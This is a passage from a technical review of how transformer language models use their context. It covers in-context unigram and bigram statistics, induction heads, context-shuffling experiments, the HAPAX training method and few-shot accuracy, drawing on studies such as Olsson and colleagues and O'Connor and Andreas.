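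These chains have vocabularies of 2 to 30 tokens, while language models have tens of thousands. If every possible row of transition probabilities remains equally likely, a larger vocabulary makes unigram counts almost useless, because random chains with many tokens use them all about equally often. With 1,000 tokens, knowing the unigram frequencies would lower the loss by roughly 0.0005 nats, and knowing the transition probabilities would lower it by about 0.42 more. These figures ignore the extra loss from having to estimate these probabilities, which is much larger for bigrams. Edelman and colleagues still found a unigram stage with vocabularies of more than three tokens, but they needed sequences of 200 tokens to tell the unigram and bigram strategies apart.

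In text, by contrast, some tokens are thousands of times more common than others, and their frequencies vary greatly from one document to the next, as those of "tiger" and "Noriega" did. A large vocabulary therefore doesn't remove the reason for a unigram stage. If anything, a large vocabulary makes pairs harder to learn from a single document, because most pairs occur only once.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied the later stage with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. They trained small GPT-2 models on web text and found that the number of training updates before induction heads form is about

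U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where B is the number of texts per update and C is their length in tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. The formula also fitted existing models with up to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

Induction heads thus form after less training text when contexts are longer, whereas in Gibson and colleagues' theory longer sequences delay them. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer texts help because each update contains more tokens and more repeated pairs. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads never formed.

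Induction heads also need pairs to repeat reliably. Aoyama and colleagues generated sequences from the bigram frequencies of web text, controlling how often a token reappeared and how often the same token followed it as before. When 10% of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time. A model could still benefit from in-context unigram frequencies when pairs repeat too unreliably for induction heads to form.

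### Competition from corpus bigrams

The other major difference is that a language model can store useful bigrams in its weights. In Bietti and colleagues' task, most transitions are the same in every sequence, and the model learned these corpus bigrams first and the induction head more slowly. The second layer's output matrix also improved early, but this only slightly improved predictions of the characters that follow triggers. Any in-context unigram stage was much less prominent than in Edelman and colleagues' task.

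The one-layer model's accuracy of about 55% after repeated triggers is better evidence that context can help without an induction head. The correct characters were chosen at random from 65 for each sequence, so predictions based only on corpus statistics would be right less than 2% of the time. The rest of the accuracy must come from the context, probably because a character that always follows a trigger is unusually common in that sequence.

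The two sources can also conflict in the trained two-layer model. When the triggers varied between sequences, the model usually predicted the character that the induction head had found in the context. But if that character was already among the most likely according to the corpus statistics, the model tended to make the corpus prediction instead.

Competition could also change the order in which a language model learns. In the Markov-chain task, a model that can't yet use in-context bigrams can only use unigram counts. A language model also has bigram statistics from its training corpus, which lower its loss at nearly every position. In-context unigram frequencies could still lower the loss further, but the loss need not plateau at the level that unigram counts alone would give.

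### Is there an in-context unigram stage in pretraining?

There is good evidence that language models learn unigram frequencies early in training, but these are frequencies in the training corpus, not in the current context. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found that models in the Pythia family encode them within a few thousand training steps. A model at this stage assigns "the" a higher probability than "Skarholm" in any text, even one where "Skarholm" has just appeared.

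The timing is also too imprecise to establish an order. Pythia trains on 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens at each step, and with these values Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads form after only about 390 steps. The model could learn corpus unigrams first, leaving little time for a separate in-context unigram stage before induction heads form.

Plateaus in the loss don't show whether a model counts statistics in its context either. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar. Their loss went through clear stages, and in the early ones they relied on bigrams and trigrams. But the grammar was the same for every sentence, so the models could learn these statistics during training and had no need to count them in the context.

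The idea that language models go through an in-context unigram stage is therefore inferred from Markov chains, and these studies have not observed it directly. Aoyama and colleagues tracked induction heads but did not test whether earlier checkpoints counted single tokens, and Edelman and colleagues left open how far their findings extend to natural language. A direct test would compare the predictions of checkpoints from before induction heads form with both corpus and in-context frequencies. If such a checkpoint gave "Skarholm" a higher probability after one mention, even following a word that had never preceded it, that would be evidence of in-context counting, unless the topic alone explained the increase.

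## What remains when word order is destroyed

Shuffling a context keeps its unigram counts but destroys nearly all of its bigrams. If we shuffle the tokens before the third "Captain" in the ferry passage, "Orlu" still makes up 2 of the 55 tokens, but the chance that it directly follows an earlier "Captain" at least once is about 7%. A model that still predicted "Orlu" as well as before would have to be relying on which words occurred rather than on their order.

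Experiments of this kind usually leave the most recent words in order, so that the current sentence still makes sense. They compare the loss when the older words are intact, shuffled or missing. *Learning from Context* (2026) illustrates this with invented probabilities for the word "oven" at the end of a sentence about a chef: 20% with the older words intact, 10% with them shuffled and 5% without them. Removing the older words raises the loss by 1.39 nats and shuffling them raises it by 0.69, so half of their benefit comes from their order.

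### Retraining on altered contexts

A model that has never seen scrambled text may predict badly simply because the text is strange. To avoid this, O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained a new model for each way of altering the context. All of them had the GPT-2 architecture and learned from WikiText-103. Each read 512 tokens of altered text and then up to 512 tokens of intact text, and only the intact tokens counted toward the loss. The measure, called ablated information, is

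A = (L_altered − L_intact) / (L_none − L_intact),

where L_altered is the loss with the 512 extra tokens altered, L_intact the loss with them unaltered, and L_none the loss of a model that never receives them. A value of 0 means that the alteration costs nothing, and a value of 1 means that the altered text is as useless as no text.

| Change to the 512 extra tokens | Information removed, next 256 tokens | Information removed, 256 tokens after that |
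|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle blocks of three words | 31% | 50% |
| Substitute the preceding 512 tokens of the article | 55% | 69% |
| Shuffle the words inside each block of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle blocks of three within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |

When all words are shuffled, word identity alone provides 59% of the information for the nearer tokens and 16% for the farther ones. Shuffling blocks of three instead leaves 69% and 50%, so local co-occurrence adds 10 points in the nearer range and 34 in the farther one. The remaining 31% and 50% depend on longer stretches of text.

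Substituting older text left 45% in the nearer range and 31% in the farther range. The older text shares many of the article's names as well as its topic and style, so these figures probably overestimate the contribution of topic alone. In the nearer range, the right words in random order left 14 percentage points more than older text in its proper order, which suggests that the exact words matter beyond the topic. In the farther range, the older text left about twice as much as the shuffled words.

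Order may matter more in the farther range because the model has already read at least 256 intact tokens there. Those tokens reveal the topic and many of the article's usual words, so the extra text can mostly add specifics, such as how a name continues. O'Connor and Andreas did not test this explanation.

The results also suggest that keeping words near their original neighbors and roughly in place matters more than preserving exact bigrams. Shuffling the order of three-word blocks keeps about two-thirds of neighboring pairs. Shuffling the words inside each block keeps only about a quarter, yet it removes less information in both ranges. Similarly, keeping only the nouns, in their original order, removes 20% of the information in the nearer range, about half as much as shuffling all the words.

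These percentages are shares of a small total. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by about 4%, or 0.04 nats, so 84% of the information in the farther range is roughly 0.03 nats. Overfitting also distorts these figures. In the farther range, models that received only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs did better than models that received the whole text, although deleting words can't add information. O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the shortened text gave the models less to overfit.

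Neither range exactly matches the in-context learning score. The nearer range includes tokens with almost no intact text before them, and the farther range measures the effect of adding 512 tokens to an already long context.

### Shuffling only at evaluation

Other researchers shuffled the context of trained models and found that word order hardly mattered beyond about 50 tokens. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He et al., 2018) gave an LSTM 300 words of context. Shuffling the words more than 50 back did not change the loss, but replacing them with random text raised it. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (Subramanian, Collobert et al., 2020) shuffled the first 256 of a transformer's 512 tokens. Starting about 50 tokens after the shuffled part, the loss was almost the same as with intact text.

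Unfamiliar input can only add to the damage, so the lack of retraining can't explain why these tests found less damage than O'Connor and Andreas did. Khandelwal and colleagues describe their measured losses as upper bounds for this reason. When O'Connor and Andreas altered the context only at evaluation, deleting words raised the loss considerably, even where it had barely raised it after retraining.

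Much of the disagreement is a matter of scale. A difference of 0.03 nats is most of the benefit that O'Connor and Andreas were breaking down, but it is nearly invisible on a graph of the total loss. Subramanian and colleagues' transformer also gained little from distant context. On novels, its perplexity was 16.95 when its heads could attend to 512 tokens and 17.88 when they could attend to only 64, a difference of 0.05 nats. The LSTM's fixed-size state may also not retain the order of distant words at all.

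The same caution applies to much longer contexts. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) shuffled up to 6,000 distant tokens in a transformer's 8,192-token context, and the model's overall perplexity barely changed. But intact text more than 2,000 tokens back hardly improved it either.

### Newer models and fully shuffled text

These models are small and old. In *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, Barenholtz (2026) found that order still helps the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at distances of nearly 1,000 tokens. Barenholtz took 30 tokens from the middle of each of 449 documents and measured how well the model predicted them after up to 1,024 tokens of intact or shuffled context. The advantage of intact order, per token of added context, fell roughly in proportion to 1/distance. Measured in nats, it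 fell slightly faster, with an exponent of 1.18. At that rate, the order of tokens 100 to 1,000 back helps about two-thirds as much as the order of tokens 10 to 100 back.

This comparison is biased toward order, because the shuffled version scrambles even the words just before the prediction. A model that can't follow the current sentence may be unable to use what came earlier. When Barenholtz shuffled only one distant stretch and left everything nearer intact, the damage fell off faster, with an exponent of about 1.3. Shuffling whole sentences mattered mainly within the last 100 tokens. Farther back, most of the benefit came from intact sentences, whatever their order, which agrees with the small effect of shuffling sentences in O'Connor and Andreas's experiment.

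*The Direction of Ignorance* examines how closely the predictions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models follow corpus unigram frequencies. In intact Wikipedia passages, the predictions followed these frequencies less closely as the context grew. When all the tokens in a passage were shuffled, the predictions followed them closely at every position. A model that was good at counting tokens in context would have moved toward the passage's own frequencies. The result is only limited evidence against counting, because common words have similar frequencies in the passage and the corpus, and because a model may count differently when the text makes sense.

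Shuffling tokens also does more damage than shuffling words. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models had to extract the answer to a competition mathematics problem from a written solution. They got 62–90% of the answers right when the solution's words were shuffled, but two of the models got only 1% and 3% when its tokens were shuffled. When random words of similar frequency replaced the solution's words, accuracy was at most 3%. These are accuracies, not losses, but they show why the unit matters. If a tokenizer splits "Skarholm" into "Skar" and "holm", a word shuffle keeps the name whole and a token shuffle breaks it. The benefit of knowing that "holm" follows "Skar" therefore counts as word identity in the word shuffle and as word order in the token shuffle.

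### A bag of words also reveals the topic

A shuffled passage still reveals its topic, which makes related words more likely even if they have not occurred yet. Even a perfect result for shuffled text would therefore not show that a model counts words. In those models, counting words without regard to order can account for at most the 59% that survived shuffling in the nearer range, and some of that must come from topic.

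One way to separate the two is to delete only the earlier occurrences of the word to be predicted, as Khandelwal and colleagues did with their LSTM. For words that had last occurred more than 50 words back, removing all the distant context raised perplexity by 12% (0.11 nats), while removing only the word's own earlier occurrences raised it by 2% (0.02 nats). So less than a fifth of the benefit of distant context depended on the word having occurred there. For words that had occurred within the last 50, deleting those occurrences raised perplexity by almost 9%, compared with 3.5% for removing the distant context.

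The LSTM used distant text mostly as a guide to topic and nearby text as a source of words to repeat. The small gains from adding a cache to a transformer suggest that it probably relies more than the LSTM did on the specific words in distant text.

### A list of nouns, read twice

In *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022) separated the effects of word identity and word order, using lists of random nouns so that a shared topic would not confound the comparison. In their short story, Mary writes down a list of ten nouns, has a cup of coffee and reads the list again. The second list contained the same nouns in the same order, the same nouns in a new order, or ten different nouns. The table gives the loss on the second list as a percentage of the loss on the first, leaving out the first noun of each list.

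| Model | Same order | New order | Different nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained on web text | 2% | 58% | 96% |
| Same architecture, trained on WikiText-103 | 88% | 92% | 99% |

Having already seen the nouns in a different order lowered GPT-2's loss by 38 points, from 96% to 58%. Seeing them in the same order lowered it by another 56 points. For the model trained on much less text, these reductions were 7 and 4 points. Smaller versions of that model, with one and three layers, recalled some of the nouns but were insensitive to their order. The three-layer model's loss was 85% for both the repeated and the reordered list.

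The order effect in GPT-2 depends on more than in-context bigrams. Nearly every noun in the lists comes right after a comma. By the start of the second list, nine different nouns have followed a comma once each, as have three other words in the story. Bigram counts therefore give each of these nouns a probability of about 1/12, whatever the order. To predict which noun comes next, the model has to use the noun before the comma. In-context bigrams could explain some of the 38 points but none of the 56.

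The 38 points probably understate how much information GPT-2 retains about the nouns. If its loss on a noun is 10 nats in the first list, 58% of that is 5.8 nats. In-context unigram frequencies would give each noun a probability of about 1 in 70, or a loss of 4.2 nats. A predictor that stored the list and excluded each noun once it had appeared would average 1.4 nats. GPT-2 does worse than both, most likely because it assigns too much probability to the noun that came next in the original order. Shuffling can therefore make a copying model appear to retain less about the words than it does.

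The story is also unusual because it includes an announcement of the repetition, although scrambling that announcement made no difference to GPT-2. Writers also seldom repeat ten unrelated words in a row. The percentages show what the model can do when a list is repeated, but they can't be used to divide up the loss on ordinary text.

Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024), in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, repeated the test on Pythia models with lists of three nouns. The loss on repeated nouns began to fall after about 1 billion training tokens. According to the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads form in Pythia at a similar point, around 0.8 billion tokens. By the end of training, the loss was near zero for repeated nouns in all but the two smallest models, while it changed by less than 10% for different nouns. Because the test only compared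 repeated nouns with different ones, it can't show whether the models learned to recall nouns before they learned their order.

### Free recall in open models

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested larger models without announcing a repetition. They used the base and instruction-trained versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2). The method, taken from *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025), resembles free recall, in which psychologists ask people to name the items on a list in any order. Each model read 500 common words in random order, then one word from the middle of the list a second time. The researchers recorded the probability of each of the remaining words on the list as the next token and averaged the results over 5,000 random orders.

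In-context unigram frequencies would give each of these words a probability of 0.2%. Bigram counts would give 100% to the word that had followed the repeated one. In five of the eight models, that word got the highest probability, and the curve was nearly flat elsewhere. But the peak reached only 7% in base Gemma, 4% in instruction-trained Mistral and about 0.5% or less in the other three.

A low probability of copying is reasonable here, because 500 words without a repeat are evidence that the list is not about to start again. Instruction-trained Llama gave the successor a probability of only 0.07% in the 500-word test, but when the prompt contained examples of short lists followed by exact copies, it continued a new list in the right order with a probability of 98%. How much a model copies therefore depends on whether the context contains examples of copying.

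In instruction-trained Mistral, disabling the 100 heads with the highest induction scores lowered the successor's probability from about 4% to 1.4%, while disabling 100 other heads raised it to 7%. In base Gemma, disabling either set of heads nearly eliminated the peak, so the effect there was not specific to induction heads.

The flat part of the curve could come from a model that counts words and gives old and recent ones equal weight. It could also come from a model that ignores the list, because every list contained the same 500 words. Only a comparison with words outside the list could show that counting had raised the listed words' probability.

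### Where attention goes

Attention shows more directly which parts of the context a model uses. In Oskin's measurements of Mistral-7B on 2,048-token excerpts from novels, about 60% of attention went to "sinks", mainly the start of the text and newlines, where a head can place its attention when it has nothing to add. Of the rest, roughly half went to the last 64 tokens, 18% to content words farther back, 17% to distant function words and punctuation, and only 3.4% to tokens that followed an earlier match, which are the ones an induction head attends to.

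We can't conclude that induction provides 3.4% of the reduction in loss. Oskin ran the test of agreement with Mistral's top choice, described earlier, on 16 heads for each of several targets. The last row gives the earlier result for comparison.

| Where the attention goes | Share of attention outside sinks | Gain in agreement with Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Current token, previous token, 9–16 tokens back | 22% | at most 0.08 points |
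| 17–64 tokens back | 13% | 0.3 points |
| Function words at least 65 tokens back | 17% | 0.1 points |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18% | 1.6 points |

Distant function words and distant content words get almost the same attention, but the gains from them differ by a factor of more than ten. Attention to the previous token contributes almost nothing directly to the prediction, but an induction head can't work without it. The gains also aren't shares of the loss, because they measure only changes in the top-ranked token.

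In Oskin's tests, a model's ability to find something far back in a document also depended on words shared between the question and the document. Each long document contained a seven-digit code attached to a keyword, along with three similar codes as decoys. When the question used the keyword, Mistral retrieved 72 of 81 codes from 32,000 tokens back. When the question only described what the keyword referred to, as "the pet" describes a cat, Mistral retrieved 6 of 81. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters retrieved 77 of 82 codes with the keyword and none with the description.

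Oskin calls what attention reads at such distances "a bag rather than a sequence". Mistral still retrieved every code, with its digits in the right order, when all the distant tokens, including the digits themselves, had the same position. It could do this because it had encoded each token's surroundings when it first processed the text. The bag therefore preserves the order within passages, which is much more information than word counts.

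The limits on using descriptions appear at distances far beyond the 500 tokens that the in-context learning score covers. Mistral found 95% of the codes by description alone when they were 1,000 tokens back. Both related and repeated words can therefore help prediction within the range of the score.

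## How much of the gain lies on tokens that copying can predict

Shuffling the context shows how much a model depends on word order. Another approach leaves the context alone and sorts the predicted tokens by whether they complete a pair that has already occurred. Copying could explain the gain if token 500 is easier to predict than token 50 mainly because late tokens complete such pairs more often, but it can't be the whole explanation if other tokens become easier by as much.

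### The case for induction heads

The best-known evidence for copying comes from early training. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters and found that the in-context learning score jumps in models with more than one layer, which they call the phase change. The jump happens after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens and takes the score from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stays. More than 75% of the final score forms in this window, so the score before it is usually below 0.1 nats. Before the phase change, the loss largely stops falling around the 50th token of the context, while afterwards it keeps falling well past that point.

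Induction heads form in the same window, and predictions of repeated tokens change the most. In the opening paragraph of Harry Potter, for example, the models suddenly become much better at completing "Dursleys", a repeated name that the tokenizer splits into pieces.

One-layer models can't form induction heads, and their score never rises much. To test whether this is the reason, Olsson and colleagues changed how attention works. A head normally decides where to attend by comparing the current token with a vector called a key at each position. In the modified models, each head could blend the key at position j with the one before it:

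k_j → a · k_j + (1 − a) · k_{j−1},

where training sets a between 0 and 1. A head can then find positions by the token that precedes them, which usually requires a previous-token head in an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change did go through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

Disabling heads one at a time gives the most direct evidence. In small attention-only models, almost all of the score depended on induction heads from the start of the phase change to the end of training. These models suit the test because the only path that bypasses attention depends on the current token alone, so any gain from earlier tokens must come through attention heads.

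Disabling most of the other heads increased the score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context, so the context can contribute more when the model's general knowledge is damaged. The change in score from disabling a head therefore doesn't measure that head's share of the score. A head that lowers the loss at every position can still reduce the difference in loss between two positions.

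### Other explanations for the jump

Olsson and colleagues caution that they had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, so two events that appear simultaneous could be some distance apart in training. They add that the phase change could be when models learn to combine attention heads across layers in general. Induction heads would then be one of several results, and other combinations of heads could provide part of the gain, especially in large models, which have room for more of them.

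The experiments with disabled heads covered only small models. Olsson and colleagues consider the results suggestive for models with feed-forward blocks, because a feed-forward block can depend on several heads at once. Disabling one head may have little effect because another can replace it, or too large an effect because it disrupts the block. The evidence is also stronger for the phase change than for the end of training, since the score can stay constant while the way the model achieves it changes.

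Even in small models, an induction head does more than match exact pairs. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing the attention of induction heads in two-layer models with a rule that attended only to the first token and to tokens that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. This recovered about 65% of the loss that disabling a head added. Adding matches of two tokens to the rule recovered another 10%. The remaining quarter must come from attention that neither rule describes, such as looser matches or some counting of single tokens.

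### What the score contains without induction heads

The small scores before the phase change and in one-layer models must have other sources. In-context unigram frequencies are an obvious candidate, since one layer can compute them and small transformers trained on Markov chains learn to use them before bigrams. Olsson and colleagues also mention simple copying heads, which attend to earlier tokens that are plausible next tokens. After "Captain", such a head could attend to any earlier token that looks like a surname, and so favor "Orlu" without using what followed "Captain" before. Topic and long-range grammatical links could account for the rest.

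One-layer models have copying heads of this kind, but their score stays low. Olsson and colleagues use this to argue that these heads aren't the main source of the gain in two-layer models. The low score is also good evidence that counting single tokens doesn't alone produce a score of 0.4 nats. If anything, a one-layer model should gain more from counting than a deep one, because caches helped weak models most.

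But the one-layer models had only 12 heads, which also had to handle everything that depends on the last few words. A deeper model could count better, for example by joining the pieces of a name in one layer and matching the whole name in the next. The modified one-layer models could have gained some of this ability too, because keys that contain two neighboring tokens help a model recognize a name split into two pieces.

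### Training without credit for copying

In *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) removed the incentive to copy during training, rather than disabling heads in a finished model. They later revised the paper and renamed it *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They call their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, the term for words that occur only once in a text.

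HAPAX leaves a token out of the training loss, but keeps it in the model's input, if it and the token before it have already occurred as a pair in the same context. The first token of a repeated passage still counts toward the loss, because the token before it is not part of the match.

Şahin and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens. The ordinary model learned from all of them, while the HAPAX model learned from all but the 31.7% that completed a repeated pair. A stricter version also left out pairs of similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a leading space, which removed 52.5% of all tokens.

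The HAPAX model copied much less than the ordinary model. When continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, its accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, and the stricter version's was 89% lower. In a task with worked examples where the answer was always the first of five listed words, accuracy fell from 96% to 17%. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads placed more than 80% of their attention, on average, on the token that induction would copy, compared with only one head in the HAPAX model.

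Some matching survived because it doesn't need a reward for copying. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest matching score among the untrained model's heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word, and they provide information that later heads may tend to match on.

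Attempts to suppress induction heads directly had failed. When Şahin and colleagues penalized the usual attention pattern, the model learned to copy by attending one position away from the usual one. When they repeatedly reset induction heads to random weights in a smaller model, it developed about three times as many induction heads as a normally trained model of the same kind. A model can thus find another way to copy as long as copying lowers its loss.

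### The score with and without repeated pairs

In two additional training runs, the ordinary model's score peaked at 0.45 nats after 1,600 steps and then settled at 0.42. The peak came after about 3.4 billion tokens, within the range that Olsson and colleagues give for the phase change. The HAPAX model's score stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became increasingly negative.

The timing suggests that the HAPAX model's low score isn't mainly due to learning from fewer tokens, although that could weaken the model regardless of which tokens are missing. By about step 2,350, the HAPAX model had learned from as many tokens as the ordinary model had when its score peaked, yet the HAPAX model's score was falling.

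Şahin and colleagues also calculated the score from texts where neither token 50 nor token 500 completed a repeated pair. On these tokens, the ordinary model's score grew gradually. According to *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

The jump in the ordinary score therefore seems to come from tokens that complete repeated pairs, as Olsson and colleagues would expect. But there is also a smaller, slower gain on other tokens, which exact copying of pairs can't produce. Şahin and colleagues show the score on these other tokens only in graphs, so there is no reliable percentage for either part of the gain.

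### A changing mix of tokens

Repeated pairs become more common as a text gets longer, so they can account for most of the score even if the loss on them hardly changes. The table gives an invented example.

| | Token 50 | Token 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that complete a repeated pair | 10% | 25% |
| Average loss on those tokens | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Average loss on all other tokens | 3.5 | 3.4 |
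| Average loss on all tokens | 3.33 | 2.95 |

The score is 0.38 nats, although the loss fell by only 0.2 on tokens that complete repeated pairs and 0.1 on other tokens. If 25% of tokens at both positions had completed repeated pairs, the score would have been 0.125. The other 0.255 comes from the growing share of tokens that complete repeated pairs.

Only part of this 0.255 is a benefit of copying. The pairs that recur most are common ones such as "of the", on which a model would have a low loss even if it used only the previous word and corpus bigram statistics.

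The same effect makes the remaining tokens harder to predict. At token 50, "of the" may not have occurred yet, so a "the" that follows "of" can still count as a token that copying can't predict. By token 500, "of the" probably has occurred, and unusual words make up more of the remaining group. The score on tokens outside repeated pairs is therefore likely to underestimate how much the context helps with them, which makes a positive score stronger evidence that the context helps than it seems.

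Comparing the full model with its own short-window version, separately for each type of token, avoids this problem because both predict the same tokens.

### What the HAPAX model learns instead

The HAPAX model's training loss counted only tokens that had not already followed the preceding token. The model could therefore lower its loss by assigning less probability to tokens that would repeat an earlier pair, so it is not simply an ordinary model without copying.

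At the last "no" in the ferry passage, the earlier successors are "dogs", "bicycles" and "unpaid". Suppose a model gives these three words a combined probability of 60%. If none of them comes next, ruling them out could make every other token 2.5 times as likely, which would lower the loss by 0.92 nats. A longer text has more successors to rule out, so this strategy helps more at later positions. Some of the HAPAX model's gain on tokens outside repeated pairs could come from it. Over all tokens, however, avoiding repetition raises the loss, which explains how the score can become negative.

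The HAPAX models show signs of such avoidance. Şahin and colleagues examined the ten heads with the strongest induction pattern in the HAPAX model and found that six lowered the probability of the token that induction would copy. In a task that asks whether a review is positive or negative, the larger HAPAX model was right 29% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy rose to 87% when all the examples in the prompt had the opposite label to the correct answer. A model that avoided repeating the examples' label would then be left with the right one.

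For this reason, the difference between the two models' scores doesn't measure the share of the gain due to copying. The ordinary model's scores are more informative, because it learned from every token. But its scores on tokens outside repeated pairs are also worse than they could be, because it assigns some probability to copies that turn out to be wrong.

### How much repetition induction heads need

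HAPAX removes the reward for completing repeated pairs, but it doesn't show how much reward a model needs to learn copying. The experiment in which Aoyama and colleagues varied how often tokens and pairs repeat gives an estimate. Let f be the share of tokens that have already occurred earlier in the sequence with a successor, and r how often the same successor follows again. Across 60 small models trained on sequences of 64 tokens, induction heads formed roughly when

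r > 0.156 · f^(−0.378).

The same successor has to follow a repeated token about 20% of the time if half of all tokens are repeats, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are. The strength of the induction pattern was more than twice as sensitive to this reliability as to the frequency of repeats.

Multiplying f by r gives the share of tokens that complete a repeated pair. In the HAPAX training data, this share was about 0.317. Since f can't exceed 1, r must have been at least 0.317, which is above the boundary for every possible f. If the formula also holds for texts of 2,048 tokens, ordinary training data repeats pairs much more reliably than induction heads require. HAPAX reduces r to zero among the tokens that count toward the loss, so the formula predicts no induction heads.

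Repeated pairs alone aren't enough for induction heads to form. Aoyama and colleagues also added repetitions to sequences generated from distributions in which the next token did not depend on the current one. The attention pattern of induction heads did not appear, even with f and r both at 0.9. Near the boundary, induction heads formed only when the data also had a few very common tokens and groups of tokens with similar successors, as language does.

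These results predict whether induction heads form, but not how much the heads lower the loss. A model may form them because repeated pairs are common, but part of its gain on those pairs may still come from simpler statistics.

### The score and few-shot accuracy

Copying could account for most of the in-context learning score without being the main way that models learn tasks from examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the score with few-shot accuracy in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To measure few-shot accuracy, they gave each model ten worked examples and a new question. In a task on capital cities, for instance, a model might see "Greece: Athens" and "China: Beijing" and have to complete "Egypt" with "Cairo".

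They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on normal prompts for a task. They then inserted this average into prompts with scrambled answers and measured how much it raised the probability of the correct answer.

Induction heads and function-vector heads rarely coincide. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads of each type did not overlap at all. But function-vector heads also tend to have fairly high induction scores, so disabling induction heads can also disable some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, disabling heads of one type while keeping the strongest heads of the other type active.

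In models with more than 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads then lowered few-shot accuracy only about as much as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads lowered it considerably. The in-context learning score depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, neither type mattered much more than random heads.

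Olsson and colleagues found near-total dependence in small models, but those models were attention-only, so their finding may not conflict with the last result. The shrinking difference could mean that large models rely less on exact copying for their score, or that they spread copying over more heads. Yin and Steinhardt did not split the score by type of token, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

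In the HAPAX experiments, on tasks whose answers did not appear in the prompt, the ordinary model and the HAPAX model both stayed below 3% accuracy until about step 3,000 and then improved together. The ordinary model's in-context learning score had peaked long before then, while the HAPAX model's was falling. The sudden rise of the score is therefore a poor guide to when a model can learn such tasks from examples.

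### Three types of token

HAPAX divides tokens into those that complete a repeated pair and all others. This division has two drawbacks for measuring how much counting contributes. It assigns every repeated pair to copying, including "Captain Orlu", where counting single tokens could already provide most of the reduction in loss. It also groups tokens that have not yet appeared in the context with tokens that have appeared after a different token, although only tokens that have already appeared can benefit from in-context unigram frequencies.

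The table splits the 89 tokens of the ferry passage into three types, treating "The" and "the" as different tokens.

| Type of token | Number | Example | What earlier text can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| New token | 49 | "gangway" | Topic, style and grammar |
| Repeated token in a new pair | 20 | the second "Skarholm" | Topic, style, grammar and unigram counts |
| Repeated pair | 20 | the third "Captain Orlu" | Topic, style, grammar, unigram counts, bigram counts and copying |

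Under HAPAX, the 20 repeated pairs would not count toward the loss. Half of them are in the final repetition of the notice. In the whole passage, 45% of tokens have occurred before, compared with only 29% of those that would still count. Training this way would reward a model less for favoring words that have already appeared, so HAPAX may suppress unigram counting along with copying.

The useful measurement is the drop in loss from a short window to the full context, for each type of token, at token 50 and at token 500. Counting and exact copying can't help on new tokens and take probability away from them, so any gain there has to come from sources such as topic and style. A larger gain on repeated tokens in new pairs would be evidence for unigram counting, particularly if the topic control, which uses counts from a different document on the same subject, did not reproduce it.

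Even this type of token doesn't test counting alone. In the ferry passage, the first "notice" follows "The" and the last follows "the", so a head that treats the two as equivalent could find the earlier "notice" by induction. Excluding pairs of similar tokens, as the stricter version of HAPAX does, would reduce this problem, but it would also remove many tokens that no head could copy.

The type also contains many tokens on which counting has little effect. Of the 20 in the ferry passage, 15 are punctuation marks or common words such as "the" and "in". The other five are "Captain" (twice), "unpaid", "Skarholm" and "notice". An average over all 20 could hide a large benefit on those five, so names and other rare words need separate results.

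Earlier studies found that distant text helps models predict repeated and distinctive words, but they didn't make this distinction. Cífka and Liutkus found that proper nouns kept benefiting from longer contexts after most other words had stopped. Sun and colleagues found that text more than 2,000 tokens back helped only a small set of tokens, such as those the model could copy from it. A name can belong to any of the three types, and when a model could copy a word, it could often also predict it by counting.

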